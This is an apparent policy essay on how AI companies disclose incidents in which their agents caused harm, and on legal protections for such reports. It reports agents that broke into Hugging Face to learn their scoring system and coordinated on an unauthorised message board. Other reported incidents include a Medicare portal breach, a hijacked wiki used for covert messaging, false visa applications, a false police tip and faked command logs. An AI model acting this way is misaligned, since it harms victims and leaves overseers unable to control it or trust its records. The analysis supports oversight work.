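An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work independently, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.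 The main purpose of the attack appears to have been to learn how the agents' scoring system worked.

According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also broken into a portal of Australia's Medicare health insurance system, exposed images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and taken over a wiki in Germany to exchange messages secretly. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In October it disclosed that one model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website and another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

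The table shows how long the companies took to identify and report four of these incidents. The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government documents. The Anthropic dates come mainly from Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | When those affected learned of it |
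|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack by 16 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May to August | Late September | By early October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

#### How much of the disclosure was voluntary

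The companies had no general duty under US law to publish these incidents. Narrower laws cover leaks of personal data, and public companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains.

But a company with no legal duty to disclose an incident can still do so under pressure. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. Other incidents came out only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

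The Medicare disclosure comes closest to being voluntary. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). But OpenAI found the breach in a review that followed the revelations about Hugging Face (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

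#### The order of the inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to the summer, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If Axios is right, that disclosure cannot have caused the investigation but may have widened it, because in mid-October the FTC demanded documents about the safety incidents. Later that month the agency also sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

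The Senate inquiry followed OpenAI's disclosures and drew on them. In August, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days examining the agents' behaviour. METR published their findings on 26 August. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley cited them in a letter that opened an investigation and put 16 questions to the company. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details".

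OpenAI sent its email about Medicare at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, eastern Australian time. It was still 9 September in Washington, the date on Hawley's letter. No published evidence connects the email to the letter, and OpenAI had documented the breach internally four weeks earlier.

The Australian parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon on 6 October was examining AI in general, including copyright, so the hearing is not evidence that the disclosure caused the inquiry. But the government created a task force on the breaches, and it is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law.

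These events do not establish that such consequences deter companies from disclosing incidents. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications after the FTC had confirmed its investigation. Kwon said the delay in Australia came from wanting to understand the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter. He did not mention fear of legal use in either explanation, though a company under investigation would have reason not to mention it. Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, which is a plausible reason for silence but does not show that any company stayed silent because of it.

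#### Which protection would suit these incidents

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to a verification body bound to secrecy, Services Australia, which runs the portal, would not have learned that its server accepted instructions from outsiders. Someone else could then have exploited the same weakness. If the rule had instead only made OpenAI's report inadmissible in court, the body could have warned the agency, and prosecutors could still have used the agency's own server records.

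A bar on derivative use might exclude even those records, because the agency examined its server only after reading OpenAI's email. OpenAI could support this argument with Kwon's concession that nobody might have found the breach otherwise. Hugging Face would be better placed because it announced the attack before OpenAI traced it. The bar would therefore most harm victims who could not have detected an intrusion themselves. An amnesty covering civil suits would remove both the agency's and Hugging Face's claims under the law of the state that granted it, but an American amnesty would not bind an Australian court.

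A better rule would treat a company's logs and its analysis differently. In voluntary guidance published in October, US agencies asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs of what their AI agents did, and to analyse the causes of any incident and write a report afterwards. The logs record what happened to the victim, so they should remain usable in court. The analysis, in which engineers explain what they overlooked, could be inadmissible. American hospitals already have similar protection for their error analyses, but extending it to AI incidents is an inference.

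Logs can also be wrong. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run different commands from the ones they actually ran. A victim's own records are therefore an important check on the company's account.

In October, the Trump administration's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reports, but specified no penalties (RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*). In November, it encouraged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit meant to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes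 relief for companies that suffer such attacks. Under Geller's version, Hugging Face would be protected from regulators but OpenAI would not. In either case, restraint by federal agencies would not stop private claimants from suing.

Compulsory reporting would reduce the need to reward companies for coming forward. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and OpenAI has told the Australian committee that it would welcome a duty to report. A bill in the US House of Representatives would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). It would also allow the reports to be shared with law enforcement. A company could comply with such a law by reporting only the bare facts, so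 it might still be worth protecting engineers' candid explanations.

### Weights trained on disputed data

*Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, reports that the Center for Investigative Reporting, which owns the magazine, has sued OpenAI for copyright violations and that OpenAI denies them. A company in a similar dispute might declare a model's weights to a verification body and describe the training data.

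Secrecy alone would not stop the publisher's lawyers from demanding the company's training records through the court. Making the declaration inadmissible would stop them from quoting it, but not from using those records. A bar on derivative use would give the company a new defence, because it could argue that the publisher had learned from a leaked declaration which records to ask for. An amnesty would cancel a private claim in return for information that does not help the publisher, and the government might have to compensate the publisher. The company should therefore get at most inadmissibility in this case, and only for the declaration.

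The body can avoid much of the conflict by asking for less information. To check a limit on operations, it may need the model's hash and size and the length of the training run, but not the titles of the books in the training data. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement averaged about $3,000 a work. At that rate, a declaration naming a million works could support claims of $3 billion, and no company would volunteer it. If the body needs to repeat part of the training, the secure cluster can read the data without giving inspectors a list.

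Destroying the weights is harder to reconcile with the lawsuit, because the publisher may want to show that the model reproduces its articles. A court could appoint an expert to run agreed tests on the model before it is destroyed, then keep the results and the list of training data under seal. The company could then destroy the model as promised while preserving some of the evidence against it, but the publisher couldn't run any better tests it thought of later. This too is an inference, and it would work only if the court and the body agreed on a timetable.

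### Foreign courts and legislatures

A foreign court seeking a verification body's records is bound by the four protections only if its own state has adopted them. A secrecy law in the body's home country may stop staff from complying, but the court can still order the company's local subsidiary to produce its copy. The company then loses its home country's protection, and foreign claimants can use evidence that claimants at home could not.

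Information can also reach another country lawfully through a regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets EU regulators share incident information with their American counterparts. This sharing requires an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality, but confidentiality does not prevent an American regulator from using the information in an investigation.

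Legislatures pose a different problem because they do not need to present evidence in court. On 23 November an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach after a senator requested them. Neither inadmissibility, a bar on derivative use, nor an amnesty would have prevented this release. A duty of secrecy might have bound the officials who held the messages, though legislatures often dispute that such duties limit their powers.

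Hawley sent his questions to OpenAI. If he had instead obtained a subpoena for METR's notes, METR would have had no immunity, because it is a private organisation. An international body would need immunity in every member state. In a state outside the agreement, it could reliably protect information only by not collecting it or by storing it outside that state.

Refusing to share any information would be unfair to a country that has been harmed. Australian voters had a legitimate interest in how an American company's agent got into a Medicare system, and an agreement between the United States and China might have given them no access to that information. The body could give an affected government the facts about the intrusion and withhold unrelated material about the company. The company would have to accept that a foreign parliament might publish those facts.

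### Inspectors who see an immediate danger

An inspector at a data centre might discover that a model under test is attacking a hospital's network. If secrecy were the only protection, she would have to break the rules or stay silent while patients were in danger. The other protections allow a warning, but they can obstruct the response.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could halt a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge for an order. If everything an inspector learned were inadmissible in all proceedings, the judge could not hear her evidence. A bar on derivative use could also exclude any evidence officials found by acting on her warning. An amnesty would not block the order, but it would excuse whoever had caused the danger.

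The law could let officials use her evidence to stop the danger but not to punish the company. A draft amendment from June 2026 on the House Rules Committee's website would similarly let the attorney general and the FTC use certain submissions only for a provision on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Applying that restriction to inspectors' evidence is an inference. The order would protect patients, but prosecutors would have to find other evidence for a criminal case.

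A duty to warn also needs a time limit. Anthropic's bill would require outside evaluators to report the kinds of imminent risk it lists to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But a two-terabyte file of weights can leave a data centre in under three minutes, so an inspector who sees someone copying such a file should give warning by telephone immediately and write the report later.

The threshold for issuing a warning should be lower than for shutting down a model. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Medicare breach would have fallen far below that threshold, yet Services Australia needed to know about its server. A warning to such an agency can be brief, because the agency needs to know which system to repair but not how the model works.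 Inspectors would also need protection from lawsuits over mistaken warnings given in good faith.

### Objections from victims and the public

Any rule that keeps evidence out of court can cause a victim to lose her case. By contrast, some legislators want to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and in October a House Democrat published draft legislation to do so (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

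One reply, drawn directly from clause 73 of the Northern Ireland bill, is to protect the disclosure but not facts that someone finds independently. This leaves victims much better off than a general shield would. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A victim with ample evidence of her own could still lose under that bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" that in principle encourages companies to be fully open.

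The reply doesn't help a victim who doesn't know about the harm. Services Australia had evidence on its own server but no reason to look for it. The law should therefore require prompt notice to victims and treat whatever they then find in their own records as independent evidence. This is an inference, and it goes further than clause 73, which would exclude evidence obtained as a result of the disclosure.

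The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes that developers be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so that victims would not have to prove a defect. Victims would then have less need for a company's internal analysis of its mistakes, but they would still have to show which company's model caused the harm, and they might need its logs to do so.

Protection also makes it harder for the public to check the body's conclusions. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, objected in a letter to OpenAI about the outside assessment of the Hugging Face attack that "six days of supervised access is not public release", according to Mother Jones. His objection had merit, because METR mainly examined one week of activity and did not determine when OpenAI learned of its agents' behaviour. When Hawley and another senator sent OpenAI separate inquiries, its spokesperson pointed to the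 company's own investigation, which he called extensive, and to the detailed report it had published (Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)). But OpenAI's account of its own conduct cannot settle a dispute about whether it withheld something.

Other organisations also lose information when reports stay secret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that incident reports can help people evaluate safety measures and estimate insurance risks. The body could meet part of this need by releasing reports without names, as NASA does for aviation, and by listing what it could not examine, as California now requires of auditors. The Northern Irish experience suggests that these steps would not satisfy people who distrust the body. Publishing the dates when each company discovered and reported an incident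 would help more, though this is an inference. Companies would probably resist it, since the Medicare dates embarrassed OpenAI more than the technical details did.

A company might pass damaging files through the body to keep them out of court. Suppose an engineer's email from May warns that agents are using an unauthorised message board, and the company attaches it to a declaration in August. The protection should cover the declaration but not the email, which already existed. The Florida ruling on hospital incident reports supports this distinction. The body could also record a hash of every attachment, so that a court could confirm which files the company had when it made the declaration. This use of hashes is inferred from how auditors would use them for logs.

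A disclosing company should be able to use its own evidence, as a defendant could under the 1997 British Act. Otherwise, a company that had told the body about an intrusion within an hour could not prove that it had done so. However, the company might quote the helpful parts of its analysis and claim protection for the rest. In American courts, a party that deliberately uses part of its confidential legal material may have to disclose other parts on the same subject if fairness requires. The same rule would make sense for the body's records, though no AI proposal described here includes it.

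Time limits are the remaining safeguard. The 1997 amnesty had an expiry date, which is a precedent for covering only conduct before a deadline. The protection for what a company disclosed should not expire on that date. If it did, a company could declare its 2026 training run in early 2028, and a prosecutor could obtain the declaration the following year.
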